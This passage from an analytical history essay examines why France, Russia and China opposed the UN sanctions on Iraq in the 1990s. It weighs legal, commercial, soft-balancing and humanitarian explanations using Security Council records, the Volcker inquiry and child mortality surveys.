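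### The French and Russian plans of 1999

By 13 January 1999, less than a month after the strikes, France had a plan for ending the oil embargo, and Russia had one by 16 January, according to Global Policy Forum's *UN Security Council*, an index of press reports. France wanted to ease the embargo and set up a new program to monitor Iraq's weapons, while Russia wanted to end the embargo and replace UNSCOM. The United States replied by offering to remove the limit on oil sales under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which would have left the sanctions in place.

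The Council set up three expert panels under the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, to gain time. In April Russia proposed that the Council simply adopt their recommendations, but other members blocked this. France, Russia and China then backed a draft that would lift the oil embargo once a monitoring system was working. Britain and the Netherlands wrote a rival draft offering only a suspension, with stricter conditions, and the United States came to support it in June. Russia and China restated their terms in a joint paper in September, without France.

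Lavrov said the central proposal in the three governments' draft was to move all disarmament issues into long-term monitoring. Sanctions relief would no longer have to wait until inspectors had accounted for every old weapon. Inspectors would stay in Iraq, deal with the remaining questions as they went, and watch for new weapons.

The three governments accepted a great deal of intrusion as long as the Security Council controlled it. A government that rejected outside interference on principle would not have proposed keeping inspectors in Iraq indefinitely. China wanted the Council to have "absolute control" over the new inspectors, and accused UNSCOM of misleading the Council and withdrawing from Iraq without its permission. Press reports in January 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq's leaders made such complaints harder to dismiss.

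The plans would also make sense if these governments simply thought sanctions were the wrong tool. Roger Diwan and Fareed Mohamedi, oil analysts writing for MERIP in 1995, called it "simplistic" to explain French policy by economic advantage alone. They wrote that France feared Iraq might break up to Iran's benefit, and that French officials believed outsiders could monitor and control Saddam without economic sanctions. France's 1999 plan rested on the same belief.

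If the aim was to disarm Iraq by better means, the inspectors had to return. Iraq had said in April that it would accept none until the sanctions ended. Lavrov argued that any plan had to be acceptable to Iraq because it would fail without Iraqi cooperation. That was realistic, but it let Iraq bargain over the terms of its own inspection. Gambia's ambassador objected that this only tested how palatable the plan was to Baghdad. The oil companies stood to gain from an end to the embargo whether or not the inspectors found anything.

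### Two votes in December 1999

By late November the Oil-for-Food Programme was due for renewal, and the permanent members still had not agreed on a larger resolution. The Council extended the Programme by two weeks and then, on 3 December, by another week. The Dutch ambassador said openly that the short extension was meant to keep pressure on the permanent members, as the UN Security Council's *4077th Meeting* (1999) records.

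Dejammet said that nobody could process an oil contract in seven days, and that the Council was therefore voting for something it knew could not work. France refused to take part in the vote, which some press summaries called an abstention. Qin objected to using the basic needs of Iraqi civilians "as a tool for exerting political pressure". Russia said it had proposed a better extension two weeks earlier, with faster contract reviews and more spare parts for the oil industry.

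These objections were reasonable, but they fit both the humanitarian and the commercial explanation, because an interruption would have hurt Iraqi civilians as well as the companies trading with Iraq. A veto would have hurt both groups more, because the Programme had an expiry date and blocking its renewal would have brought back the full embargo. A week later the Council gave in and renewed the Programme for the usual six months, before agreeing on the larger resolution.

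Resolution 1284 is more useful because the three governments had asked for different changes. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* described it as a compromise between those who insisted on disarmament and those who wanted the sanctions lifted. Lavrov's list of concessions supports this description. The sponsors had dropped the demand for "full cooperation" and the wording on control of Iraq's finances. They had allowed sanctions to be suspended on the basis of progress on the remaining tasks, rather than their near-completion. They had also clarified the reference to Chapter VII of the Charter so that it could not be used as a legal justification for unilateral force.

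Russia still abstained. If unauthorized force had been its only concern, the new wording should have gone a long way toward satisfying it. Lavrov still objected to "hidden dangers" in the text and to what the United States and Britain were doing outside it, including the no-fly zones and efforts to subvert the Iraqi government. Russia may have cared about force and thought new wording alone was not enough, or it may also have wanted a surer end to the sanctions.

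France had won easier approval for contracts for food, medicine, farming and education, and a larger quota of spare parts for the oil industry. It regretted that the Council had not allowed civilian flights or a full exemption for pilgrims. In September 2000, France let a civilian flight leave for Baghdad after notifying the 661 Committee, without waiting for its approval. This was one of the few ways to act against the sanctions without a vote.

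France and China disagreed about how a suspension of the sanctions should be extended. China wanted it to renew automatically as long as the inspectors' reports were good. Dejammet said that only a new Council decision should extend it, and he presented this as one of the "solid guarantees" that France had proposed. This would have let the United States restore the sanctions by vetoing an extension. That is an odd offer from a government supposedly working above all for its oil companies, which would have had to invest without knowing whether the sanctions would return in four months. France may have needed to make it to get American agreement to any suspension at all. China's position fits the sovereignty explanation much better.

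### Was the law a motive?

In these debates the three governments made a weaker legal argument than the one most often credited to them, which is that Iraq had met the terms of paragraph 22 and the Council therefore owed it an end to the oil embargo. In October 1997 Lavrov considered the nuclear file closed, but he conceded that Iraq had not yet accounted for everything, especially in the biological field. Qin said in December 1999 that "some problems still remain". After the vote that month, Burleigh pointed out that no member claimed Iraq had disarmed as required, and the speeches confirm this.

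Because paragraph 22 has no provision for partial disarmament, closing the nuclear file would not by itself have eased the restrictions on Iraq's oil exports. Dejammet seems to have understood this, because he based the case for suspension on the spirit of paragraph 21, which is more discretionary. He said that completing the new inspectors' work program should lead to the lifting of sanctions, and that progress on it should be enough to suspend them.

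The three governments were therefore asking the Council to reward partial progress, which it was allowed but not required to do. They had a stronger legal case on a second point, that the United States could not add a change of government to the conditions for ending the export ban.

The votes are weak evidence that France, Russia and China sincerely believed their legal argument. They voted against Baghdad when its breach was obvious, in November 1997 and again in November 1998, although their companies wanted its business. But the first vote imposed a travel ban on officials and the second was a condemnation, so neither cost the companies anything. The legal argument and the commercial interest both favored looser sanctions, so no government had to choose between them in these years.

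### The dispute over soft balancing

The unilateral-force explanation could be part of a broader pattern that political scientists call soft balancing, in which weaker powers use diplomacy to resist a stronger one because they worry about its power. Most of the debate about soft balancing concerns the 2003 war, but the theory can also be checked against the earlier disputes.

Robert Pape, in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), argued that other major powers had tolerated American strength because they did not expect the United States to use it aggressively. The Bush administration's doctrine of preventive war changed that expectation. Countries that could not match the American military could still delay it and make it harder to use, by refusing it bases or tying it up in the procedures of international bodies. Pape saw both tactics used over Iraq, when Turkey refused to let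 American ground troops invade from its territory and France, Germany and Russia resisted at the UN.

Paul argued instead that the second-rank powers did not expect the United States to attack them and profited from trading with it, so a military alliance against it would have been pointless and expensive. But they feared, Paul argued, that attacks on sovereign states without the Council's approval would set a precedent. By withholding that approval, they could make such attacks look illegitimate with little sacrifice. Paul applied this argument to both Iraq and the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without Council authorization.

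Brooks and Wohlforth replied that almost any disagreement with Washington will look like balancing if the only test is whether it makes American policy harder to carry out. Governments also oppose the United States to make money, to protect their own regions, to win elections, or because they think a policy is foolish. Evidence of soft balancing has to show that worry about American power changed what a government did. Brooks and Wohlforth thought the other reasons were enough to explain the opposition over Iraq. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, for example, was fighting a close election in which opposing the war was popular.

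Pape's version fits the 1990s poorly, because France, Russia and China were resisting American policy on Iraq years before the Bush doctrine, when on his account they should still have trusted American intentions. Paul's version fits Russia and China better. Both governments had opposed the military campaigns in Iraq and Kosovo, and in December 1999 Qin described the two as part of a "worrying trend" of force without the Council's consent.

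France does not fit so well, because its aircraft helped bomb Yugoslavia in March 1999, three months after the strikes on Iraq. France was evidently willing to bypass the Council when it agreed with the war and had a say in running it. Brooks and Wohlforth's view is that France objected to particular policies and wanted to protect its bargaining power, which explains this better than a general fear of American strength does.

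### Reasons left unsaid and vetoes left unused

In the debates of October 1997, December 1998 and December 1999, no French, Russian or Chinese speaker mentioned his own country's contracts or Iraq's debts to it. Lavrov did bring up Russian economic interests in June 2001, which was unusual enough to be news. Speeches to the Council are a good guide to the reasons governments expected others to accept, but the omission of contracts and debts is hardly evidence that the three governments didn't care about them.

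Concern for Iraqi civilians was the safest argument to make. Burleigh, the American representative, professed a "deep and enduring interest" in their welfare while defending the sanctions, so similar words from France or China do little to explain how they differed from the United States. Accusing the United States of breaking international law was riskier for a government that needed American goodwill. Russia needed it in 1998, having defaulted on its debts in August, but made the accusation anyway. That makes its complaints about the use of force somewhat more credible than its sympathy for Iraqi civilians, which took up little of Lavrov's speech on Resolution 1284.

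Any of the three could have vetoed Resolution 1284. Lavrov said Russia let it pass because the sponsors had made serious changes, and because a split in the Council might have led to unilateral action, possibly by force. Dejammet called it the only way open. The resolution also removed the limit on oil sales, which was good for Iraqi civilians and foreign companies, and a veto would have blocked that. By abstaining, the three governments kept those gains, avoided a rupture with Washington and took no responsibility for enforcing the result. Lavrov warned that Russia would not feel obliged to "play along" with attempts to impose the resolution by force.

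The following month, France, Russia and China did block Annan's proposal that Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, lead the new inspectors. The United States strongly supported Ekeus, but the job went to Hans Blix. The three countries could reject Ekeus without giving up oil sales or humanitarian relief, and Annan could always suggest someone else.

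## Debt, contracts and oil sales

In the Security Council, French, Russian and Chinese diplomats rarely mentioned their countries' extensive business with Iraq. Iraq owed all three countries money, was discussing large oil fields with their companies, and steered much of its trade under the Oil-for-Food Programme to their firms. It is harder to establish whether this money changed what the governments did than to establish the size of the sums, because Iraq deliberately gave business to countries that already took its side.

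### The Volcker inquiry

Most of what we know about the trade comes from the Volcker inquiry. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, ran it from 2004 with Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor. Their staff of more than seventy-five people from twenty-eight countries carried out over 1,100 interviews and collected more than twelve million pages of documents. These included the files of Iraq's oil ministry and state oil marketing company, and records from about thirty financial institutions.

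The inquiry, formally named the Independent Inquiry Committee, published its last main report in October 2005. *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* traced who bought the oil, who supplied the goods and who made illegal payments to Iraq.

The trade totals are reliable, because the money for every legal sale passed through a UN account. The inquiry's findings about Iraq's reasons are less certain. They relied partly on interviews with former leaders such as Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, and Taha Yassin Ramadan, the vice president, both in detention at the time, though their statements fit the lists of buyers that Iraqi officials had drawn up years earlier. Russia gave the inquiry no access to anyone from its energy ministry. The inquiry was looking for corruption in the Programme, so it did not try to establish why governments voted as they did.

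### Debts and oil fields

In August 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to Annan that Iraq could not repay the more than $7.8 billion it owed Russia. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, which obtained the letter, he put Russia's losses from the sanctions at over $22.7 billion and estimated that trade between the two countries had been worth about $2 billion a year in the late 1980s. Ten years of such trade would account for most of the claimed loss. But Iraq was already struggling to pay its suppliers before the sanctions began, so the letter is better evidence that Russia had a grievance than of how much it had lost. The Russian government was therefore raising its commercial interests with the UN ten months before Sergey Lavrov did so in the Council.

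Iraq owed France 25 billion francs in August 1990, a little under $5 billion (Saul 1995, *La France et la crise du Golfe 1990-1991*). More than half was for military sales. The French state's export insurer had guaranteed 17 billion francs of the debt, so most of the loss would fall on the state. Iraq also owed China money. American officials later worried that aid to Iraq would be used to repay old loans from countries such as China and Saudi Arabia (Hinrichsen 2020, *The Iraq sovereign debt restructuring*).

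The oil fields could have been worth more than the debts. In 1997 a Russian group led by the oil company Lukoil signed a contract to develop part of the West Qurna field, and China's state oil company signed one for the smaller al-Ahdab field. The French companies Total and Elf negotiated over two other large fields, Majnoon and Nahr Umar, but did not reach final contracts. The value of the deals depended on when the sanctions ended, the price of oil and who governed Iraq by then, so any estimate of what they were worth at the time is mostly guesswork.

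### Sales under the Oil-for-Food Programme

The oil and goods totals below come from Volcker and colleagues, and the debts are those described above. The percentages are shares of the $64.2 billion of oil Iraq sold and the $34.5 billion of goods it bought.

| Country | Debt claimed from Iraq | Oil its companies bought | Goods its companies sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Over $7.8 billion (2000) | $19.3 billion (30%) | $3.8 billion (11%) |
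| France | 25 billion francs (1990) | $4.4 billion (7%) | $3.0 billion (9%) |
| China | Amount unclear | $4.9 billion (8%) | $1.7 billion (5%) |

China's oil figure includes $2.2 billion in purchases by the London subsidiary of a Chinese state company. Without those purchases, China would have ranked seventh among the buyers. American and British companies together sold Iraq only about $407 million of goods.

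These national totals probably overstate how much business each favored country got. Once traders learned that Iraq preferred French companies, some pretended to be French. The Swiss-based trader Vitol bought oil as "Vitol France", a company that did not exist. Companies from the United States and elsewhere financed and bought much of the oil that Russian firms had contracted for. Thirty-six percent of the oil Iraq sold under the Programme went to the American market.

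### How Iraq chose its customers

When the Programme began in December 1996, Iraq's oil minister, Amer Rashid, worried that nobody would want to deal with a run-down industry under an untested UN scheme, and at first he was willing to sell to anyone who could send a tanker. The first buyer was an American, Oscar Wyatt. BP, Shell and Chevron soon followed, along with French and Russian companies.

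In mid-1997 Iraq began to favor friendly countries in its oil sales. In June 1998 it created a council of senior ministers under Ramadan to divide up the oil, and Saddam Hussein approved the final lists. The ministers gave preference to companies from France, Russia and China because those countries had vetoes and wanted the sanctions lifted. They stopped selling directly to American, British and Japanese companies because those companies' governments opposed lifting the sanctions. Volcker later told the Security Council that leaving so much initiative with Iraq had been a "compact with the Devil", according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

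The Russian government helped divide Russia's share of Iraqi oil among Russian companies. Its energy ministry sent Baghdad lists of the companies and the quantity each should get. The Independent Inquiry Committee obtained one from May 1999, signed by the minister. When the company Tatneft asked Iraq for more oil that year, Iraq refused, saying the ministry had not given Tatneft a quota. Russian officials told the committee that the ministry had only nominated companies and had not distributed the oil. They did say that the foreign ministry, which also ran Russian policy at the UN, had promoted Russian companies' interests in Baghdad.

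French officials also paid attention to their companies' commercial interests. According to Iraqi correspondence from October 1998, a French official who dealt with sanctions complained to Iraq that British, American and other firms were setting up offices in France to win business meant for French companies. On 22 November, Ramadan ordered Iraqi ministries to check where such companies were really registered.

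France had voted to condemn Iraq in Resolution 1205 seventeen days before that order, but Iraq protected the French preference anyway. At least in this case, Iraq seems to have rewarded a country's general position on the sanctions rather than punished single votes. French diplomats could therefore condemn Iraq now and then without expecting to lose contracts, so such votes are weak evidence of how much they valued the contracts.

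### Whether the trade followed the policy

Russia's huge share of Iraqi oil, which people often cite as evidence for the commercial explanation, may be a result of Russia's opposition to the sanctions rather than a reason for it. If Iraq gave Russia the oil because it opposed the sanctions, we would see the same figures even if Russia's motives were purely legal or humanitarian. Iraq's own account of how it chose its buyers makes this a serious problem for the commercial explanation.

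The dates support the Iraqi account. France, Russia and China were dissenting openly by early 1994, nearly three years before the first oil sale under the Oil-for-Food Programme, so profits from its contracts cannot explain how their opposition began. In June 1995 Jean-Bernard Mérimée, then the French ambassador to the UN, told reporters that the Council would have to start lifting the embargo as soon as the chief inspector gave the "green light".

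Debts and oil fields could explain the opposition, because the debts already existed in 1994 and oil companies were negotiating over fields by early 1995. But the debts also existed in 1990, when France and the Soviet Union supported the sanctions. At France's initiative, the twelve members of the European Community imposed their own embargo on 4 August 1990, before the UN did. The embargo was expensive for France, because Iraq had agreed only three weeks earlier to pay it 1.5 billion francs immediately and another 3.5 billion over six years.

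Saul thinks France joined the coalition mainly to stay close to the United States as the Cold War ended and Germany reunited. Iraq had also become less important to French business. By 1989 it was France's 41st-largest customer, although it still supplied almost 9 percent of France's imported oil. In 1990, at least, Iraq's large unpaid debt to France did not outweigh French interests elsewhere.

In defense of the commercial explanation, the debt plausibly mattered more by 1994. Iraq had left Kuwait, so easing the sanctions carried less risk, and Russia was much poorer than the Soviet Union had been. But if so, the change in the political situation made the debt a reason to oppose the sanctions, and the same change could have produced opposition without any debt.

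Other creditors behaved differently. The Gulf states were among the largest, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had more reason to fear Iraq than to hope for repayment. Japan was also owed money, yet it co-sponsored Resolution 1154, the March 1998 warning to Iraq. Trade under the Programme didn't always lead to opposition either. The Australian wheat exporter AWB was one of the biggest sellers of food to Iraq, and Australia sent troops to the invasion in 2003. These cases show that a government could have a lot of money at stake in Iraq and still support the sanctions or the war. But Australia and Japan were close American allies, so their example doesn't show how financial interests would affect a government with weaker ties to Washington.

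Reverse causation doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Once governments knew that Iraq rewarded its friends, they had a reason to stay friendly, whatever had made them friendly originally. They could also see from Iraq's treatment of American companies that a country that did not help Iraq could lose business. Ramadan told the inquiry that he and Rashid had persuaded Saddam to sell oil to American firms early in the Programme, hoping to soften American policy. When the policy did not change, Iraq gave the oil to Russian companies.

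Policy and trade could therefore have reinforced each other, so we can infer little from their growth in the same years. A change in trade unrelated to a government's policy would be more informative. Something close to that happened in the autumn of 2000, when Iraq began demanding an illegal surcharge on every barrel, to be paid outside the UN account. Total and another French company, SOCAP, which had accounted for about three-quarters of French purchases, stopped buying directly from Iraq around that time, and France dropped out of the top group of buyers. Russian companies kept paying, and between March 2001 and December 2002 they delivered more than $52 million in cash to the Iraqi embassy in Moscow.

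By 2001, Russia had much more to lose from changes to the Programme than France did. If oil purchases were driving policy, France should have become easier to persuade than Russia. This test is imperfect because French companies still sold goods to Iraq and hoped for oil fields, and that year Iraq threatened to take contracts away from countries that supported smart sanctions.

### What the money was worth

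Russia's financial interest in the oil sales was a small fraction of the $19.3 billion its companies agreed to pay, because they gained only the difference between that price and what they could resell the oil for. Iraq sold about 3.4 billion barrels under the Programme, so Russia's 30 percent came to roughly a billion barrels. Buyers refused when Iraq tried to add a surcharge of 50 cents a barrel, but it later found enough buyers at 25 to 30 cents. If Russian firms kept 30 cents on every barrel, they would have made about $300 million over the whole Programme, or some $50 million a year. The real margin varied a great deal, and the total could have been several times larger or smaller.

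The goods that these countries sold to Iraq are easier to compare with their total trade:

- **Russia** sold about $600 million a year to Iraq, when its total exports were roughly $105 billion (in 2000). That is about 0.6 percent.
- **France** sold about $500 million a year, out of roughly $300 billion, or less than 0.2 percent.
- **China** sold a little under $300 million a year, out of roughly $250 billion, or about 0.1 percent.

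France and China each sold far more to the United States than to Iraq. A government that only wanted to maximize exports would have been very careful about annoying Washington over Iraq. But this comparison is limited because the United States was not threatening to cut trade with either country over its votes on Iraq. They had little to lose by dissenting, so even a small reward might have been enough to motivate them.

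A contract too small to matter in a country's export totals can also be vital to one company, and that company will lobby harder than all the exporters with nothing at stake in Iraq. This kind of interest was strongest in Russia. State-owned Zarubezhneft bought over 168 million barrels of Iraqi oil, more than any other company, and helped the energy ministry coordinate the other Russian buyers. Russia was also owed the most relative to the size of its economy. Iraq's unpaid debt equaled about 7 percent of a year's Russian exports, and Russia badly needed money after its 1998 default.

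The commercial explanation is therefore most plausible for Russia. It is weaker for France, whose immediate business was modest, so the motive would have had to come mostly from the oil fields. For China, the sums look too small to explain much, unless its leaders placed a high value on future oil.

### The cancellation of the debt in 2004

Eighteen months after the sanctions ended, France and Russia agreed to give up most of what Iraq owed them. They did so in the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments to which China did not belong. The Paris Club (2004) agreed to cancel 80 percent of Iraq's $38.9 billion debt to its members in three stages, with the later stages depending on Iraq's cooperation with the International Monetary Fund. The Paris Club (2008) announced the last stage, which left Iraq owing $7.8 billion to all the members together. (By coincidence, this is the same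 figure that Russia had claimed for itself in 2000.)

France and Russia did not give up the money easily, which suggests that repayment mattered to them. According to Business Recorder's *Paris Club agrees to cancel 80 percent of Iraqi debt*, the United States wanted to cancel 90 to 95 percent. France proposed cancelling half at first and reviewing the matter after three years, and claimed support from Russia, Germany and Italy. PBS (2004) reported that the deal followed a year of intense American lobbying and that Russia was the last country to agree. The White House's *Global Message* (2004) expected the final reduction to exceed 90 percent, because the Club also applied a standard discount to Russian debt. Russia could therefore expect to recover less than a fifth of its claim.

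Hinrichsen, who interviewed several of the negotiators, describes the settlement as unusually harsh on creditors for its time and attributes this to American political pressure. If he is right, the cancellation is better evidence of American influence in 2004 than of what France and Russia had wanted in the 1990s. Their situation had also changed. While the sanctions lasted, Russia could offer to support them in return for its money, as Vladimir Putin had suggested in his joke to Tony Blair, but after 2003 it could no longer make that offer.

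The size of Iraq's total debt is better evidence about the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service (2011) put it at about $130 billion at the end of Saddam's rule. Hinrichsen estimates the government's total liabilities at $160 billion, more than five times Iraq's annual economic output. Compensation for the invasion of Kuwait also came out of Iraq's oil revenue before any creditor could collect. France and Russia could not have expected full repayment any time soon, even if the sanctions had ended in 1995. Their claims were worth much less than their face value, so debt was a weaker motive than a figure like $7.8 billion suggests.

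### Oil for individuals

From about 1998 Iraq also rewarded individual politicians, former diplomats, journalists and campaigners with oil allocations, which gave them the right to buy Iraqi oil. Most had no means of shipping or refining it, so they passed the right on to a trading company for a commission, usually a few cents a barrel.

One of them was Mérimée, who had represented France at the UN from 1991 to 1995. In 2001, while he was a special adviser to Annan on European affairs, Iraq allocated him two million barrels. He used an agent to sell the right to buy the oil and received about $165,725 in a Moroccan bank account. The trading company's contract involved some $621,000 in illegal surcharges to Iraq. Mérimée told the Independent Inquiry Committee that Aziz had offered him the oil as a personal gesture because he had been a "fair negotiator" when the Council set up the Programme.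 Aziz said that Mérimée had asked for it. Iraqi records list four allocations to Mérimée, totaling six million barrels, but he said he knew of only one. He admitted knowing that Iraq was demanding surcharges but denied any role in paying them.

Iraqi records also show allocations of 11 million barrels between 1999 and 2000 in the name of Charles Pasqua, France's interior minister from 1993 to 1995. In October 1993, when France and Iraq had no diplomatic relations, Pasqua helped arrange a visit to Paris by Aziz. Pasqua's adviser, Bernard Guillet, said Aziz had offered the oil to thank Pasqua for what he had done for Iraq. Guillet also said he had told Pasqua about the offer. Pasqua denied this and said he had never received an allocation or profited from one. The inquiry found that Guillet had arranged the sale of the oil and received at least $234,000 in cash, which Guillet denied.

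These cases don't show that Iraq bought a French vote. Showing that would require evidence that Iraq paid or promised something before the decision, that the recipient could influence the decision, and that France would otherwise have decided differently. Mérimée's allocation came six years after he left the Council, and Pasqua's four years after he left the interior ministry. An official might act in the hope of a later reward, but nothing the inquiry reported shows that either man did.

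In Russia, Iraq did give oil to people who were politically active at the time. The Communist Party received allocations of 125 million barrels, some through a friendship foundation. In February 1999 the party's leader, Gennady Zyuganov, wrote to Aziz to complain that Iraq had halved the foundation's share. Zyuganov did not reply to the inquiry's questions. The Communists were among the opponents who may have pushed Boris Yeltsin to change his policy on Iraq. But they did not control Russia's vote at the UN, and they had good political reasons, apart from the oil, to attack Yeltsin for being too close to Washington.

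Iraq's methods were also poorly suited to buying particular decisions. A former Iraqi official told the inquiry that recipients did not have to do a specific favor in return and often only had to support positions that Iraq liked. Iraq sometimes gave oil to both the ruling party and the opposition in the same country. Rashid said that some people's allocations grew with how much they campaigned against the sanctions, so the money may have encouraged more campaigning. That effect would be much weaker than controlling a government's vote.

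Some recipients may have profited from policies they had nothing to do with. In October 1999 Serge Boidevaix, a retired French diplomat, wrote to Iraq's oil marketing company to ask for more than his current five million barrels. To support his request, he pointed out that the French government had already proposed letting Iraq export oil "without limits or restrictions".

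## Civilian suffering and how the three governments responded

By the end of March 1991 every government on the Security Council had good reason to believe that Iraqi civilians were in danger. For humanitarian concern to explain why France, Russia and China opposed the sanctions, they must also have acted on that belief, even when they had nothing to gain. The evidence that they did is much more mixed.

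### What the UN reported in 1991

Martti Ahtisaari, a UN under-secretary-general, took a team to Iraq in mid-March 1991, about two weeks after the fighting stopped. *Report of the UN Mission to Assess Humanitarian Needs in Iraq* (1991), which MERIP excerpted at length, describes "near-apocalyptic results" for the country's infrastructure. Baghdad had about 450 liters of water per person a day before the crisis. Districts that still had water now got 30 to 40 liters, and raw sewage was running into the river that supplied the city. The government was handing out 39 percent as much staple food as before the sanctions. Ahtisaari recommended lifting the sanctions on food immediately. Iraqi officials had barred his team from five towns, including Basra and Kirkuk.

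Resolution 687 freed food imports two weeks later, but Iraq still could not sell oil to pay for them. In July a larger mission under Prince Sadruddin Aga Khan, the Secretary-General's delegate for relief in the region, sent four teams to 16 of Iraq's 18 provinces. According to the United Nations' *Report to the Secretary-General dated 15 July 1991 on humanitarian needs* (1991), government rations covered about a third of a family's food, and diarrheal disease was four times as common as a year earlier. In most of the cases the teams examined, the obstacle to imports was a lack of money rather than a ban.

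The mission estimated that a reduced program, restoring about half of Iraq's electricity and two-fifths of its clean water, would cost $6.8 billion for a year, or $2.63 billion for the first four months. No aid appeal could raise that much, and Sadruddin saw no reason why one should, since Iraq had oil and donors were also trying to help the Horn of Africa and Bangladesh. He proposed that Iraq sell oil under UN monitoring and buy what it needed.

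Academic researchers came to similar conclusions. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) says that a Harvard team rapidly assessed children's health after the war and reported "suffering of tragic proportions". Later in 1991 the International Study Team surveyed households across the country and recorded 16,076 births and 768 child deaths since 1985. From these it estimated that about 46,900 more children under five died between January and August 1991 than would have at the earlier rate. The researchers acknowledged that many deaths had no recorded date and that mothers may have left out some of the earlier ones.

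Those eight months included the bombing, two rebellions and a mass flight of refugees, so the estimate does not measure the effect of the sanctions. A government could accept all this evidence and still blame the war, or Saddam Hussein, for most of the harm. But Iraq could not repair the damage without selling oil, and only the Council could allow that.

### The half-million figure

The best-known claim about the sanctions is that they killed half a million children. An early version came from a small 1995 survey in Baghdad, conducted under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with Iraqi government field staff. Two of the researchers estimated in a letter to the *Lancet* that the sanctions had caused 567,000 child deaths. One of them had doubts and went back to check. In 1996 and 1997, new teams, each with a foreign supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer, spoke to the same mothers and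 could not confirm many of the deaths. This correction, published in 1997, received much less attention than the original number.

The United Nations Children's Fund (UNICEF) then ran a far bigger survey between February and May 1999. In the center and south, which Saddam's government controlled, young women doctors supplied by the Iraqi health service visited 24,000 households and asked women for a full history of their births. UNICEF directly supervised a parallel survey of 14,000 households in the Kurdish north. In August, under the headline *Iraq Surveys Show 'Humanitarian Emergency'*, it announced that children in the center and south were dying at more than twice the rate of ten years earlier (UNICEF, 1999).

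UNICEF estimated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. UNICEF did not try to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the war or of Iraqi policy.

Three large surveys after the fall of Saddam, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, found no such rise. Dyson and Cetorelli set their results beside the older ones:

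| Survey | Area | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births before the sanctions | Under the sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | All Iraq | 43 | 128 (January to August 1991) |
| FAO, 1995 | Baghdad | 33 | About 245 |
| UNICEF, 1999 | Center and south | 56 | 131 (1994 to 1999) |
| Three surveys, 2004 to 2011 | All Iraq | Slightly lower in 1990 than in 1991 | About 40 (1995 to 2000) |

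With roughly 700,000 births a year, the difference between 131 and 40 deaths per 1,000 births amounts to more than 60,000 deaths annually. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted. They do not know how, but officials may have pressured the interviewers or altered the data afterwards.

The later surveys have weaknesses too. They asked women to recall deaths from years before, and older women tend to leave some out. The organizers of the 2004 survey were so sure interviewers were missing deaths that they sent the interviewers back to every household, and the rate was still low. But if UNICEF's figure is right, mothers must have left out more than two-thirds of the children they had lost, in three separate surveys, at a time when the government had no reason to protect Saddam's story. The Geneva International Centre for Justice's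 *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a campaign group's reply, defends the care UNICEF's staff took but does not explain the later results. The doubling almost certainly did not happen, although the case that Iraq faked it rests on the mismatch between surveys and on Iraq's opportunity and motive, not on a document or a confession.

UNICEF had found that child mortality was falling in the Kurdish north, where the UN ran the relief program, and defenders of the sanctions could cite this as proof that Saddam was to blame for the deaths elsewhere. UNICEF's *Questions and Answers for the Iraq child mortality surveys* (1999) rejected that inference, saying that differences in how the Oil-for-Food Programme worked in the two regions could not explain the gap in mortality. If the southern figures were false, much of the gap did not exist, and the defenders'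 argument fails.

### Why a government could have believed it

The three governments could have sincerely based their policy on UNICEF's child mortality figure even though it was false, because it looked sound in 1999. Independent experts appointed by UNICEF had checked the survey and found nothing wrong. Four years later, *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq* (Ali, Blacker and Jones, 2003) used the data to calculate a rate for each year. Tony Blair, who had good reason to doubt Iraqi propaganda, quoted the UNICEF rate to the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 as an argument for having removed Saddam.

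American and British officials mostly argued about who was to blame for the deaths. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) complained that Iraq's ambassador called the deaths genocide, while Washington and London blamed the regime and ignored the sanctions, and that neither side seemed much concerned about the children. French or Chinese officials who accepted the reported number of deaths were therefore not unusual. Iraq was also running a covert publicity campaign to spread such claims, but a government could be misled by the campaign without taking part in it.

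There was reason for concern even without the mortality figures. In March 1999 a panel set up by the Council reported that one in four young children was chronically malnourished and that only 41 percent of Iraqis had regular access to clean water. Two successive heads of the UN relief operation in Baghdad, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest at the sanctions. Dyson and Cetorelli themselves accept that the sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, and suggest that rationing and smuggling helped to keep children alive.

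But the false figures cannot explain the opposition that came before them. France, Russia and China were dissenting openly by early 1994, before the FAO survey, and the French and Russian plans to end or ease the oil embargo came seven months before UNICEF published its survey. The UNICEF survey may have made French criticism harsher in 2000, when Hubert Védrine called the sanctions cruel. If humanitarian concern started the split, it must have been based on the reports of 1991 and the visible decline in living standards that followed.

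### The relief offer of August 1991

The three governments' conduct in the summer of 1991 is useful evidence of their motives because Iraq was not yet selling oil or handing out contracts. At the start of August, the Security Council was discussing a one-time sale of $2.4 billion of Iraqi oil to pay for food and medicine. The United States and Britain opposed it, arguing that Iraq had enough currency and gold to feed itself for some time (Oil & Gas Journal's *U.N. Issue*, 1991).

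Two weeks later they sponsored a smaller offer with France, the Soviet Union and Belgium, Resolution 706, which allowed Iraq to sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Fourth Meeting* (1991) gives the vote as thirteen to one, with China in favor, Cuba against and Yemen abstaining.

The French ambassador said that his delegation had used the Sadruddin report as a basis for drafting the text, and that Iraqis should not suffer for a regime they had not freely chosen. He also said that Iraq had deceived the Council, kept UN staff out of parts of the country and refused to let Sadruddin open relief centers where people needed them, so the Council could not trust it with the money. The Chinese ambassador, Li Daoyu, thought the permitted sum was too small and asked the Council to consider raising it. He also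 wanted Iraq to have a proper role in buying and distributing the goods. The Soviet representative welcomed the relief and added that the limit on deductions for war compensation would allow Iraq to make payments on its foreign debt.

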